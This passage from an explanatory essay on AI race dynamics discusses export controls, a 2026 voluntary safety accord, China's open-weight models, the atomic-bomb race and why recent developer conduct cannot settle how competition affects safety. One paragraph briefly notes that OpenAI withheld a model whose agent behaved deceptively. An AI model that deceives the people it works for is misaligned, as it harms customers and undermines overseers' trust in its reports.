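American conduct only partly fits this pattern. The US government's export controls slow Chinese developers, though it also has military reasons for them. At home, the government restricted or delayed access to frontier models twice in mid-2026. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as a voluntary set of safety controls and audits with no penalties and no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

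China has invested heavily in making its own chips, but its leading AI companies publish model weights that American rivals can study. This would be odd if China were trying to win a secret race, although the companies' interests may differ from the state's. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects expert papers on whether the greater danger is the race itself or the uncertain period before AGI.

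Governments may also race against a rival that is further behind than they think. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged a delay for more calculations, but the American government worried that Germany might be ahead. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. Washington and Beijing can test each other's public models, but they know much less about what the other side's developers keep private.

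### Why recent conduct cannot settle the question

The original race model has one finish and one winner, whereas frontier developers compete over successive releases. OpenAI could skip GPT-6.1 Astra because it expected to sell a better model soon. The race model therefore overstates the pressure around an ordinary release, though it may fit a race to AGI better.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the game model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. A deceptive AI agent would have harmed OpenAI's own customers and reputation first. Safety also doesn't always slow a developer down commercially, since customers prefer an agent that asks permission and reports honestly. So OpenAI had ordinary business reasons to withhold the AI model, but those reasons would be weaker if the danger fell mostly on outsiders.

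Finally, the model draws each team's capability independently. In practice followers learn from leaders, so a leader that slows down may slow its followers too.

Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done in September 2026 with ten close rivals, or with none. Comparing 2026 with earlier years doesn't isolate the effect of field size, because the models also became more capable and their misbehaviour more visible. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, since the public is more likely to hear about a cancelled launch than a shortened test. A better test would check whether developers spend less time than usual on safety work just after a rival releases a stronger model. Inspectors with access to internal schedules could do this, but they would learn only how developers behave in fields of the sizes that have existed.
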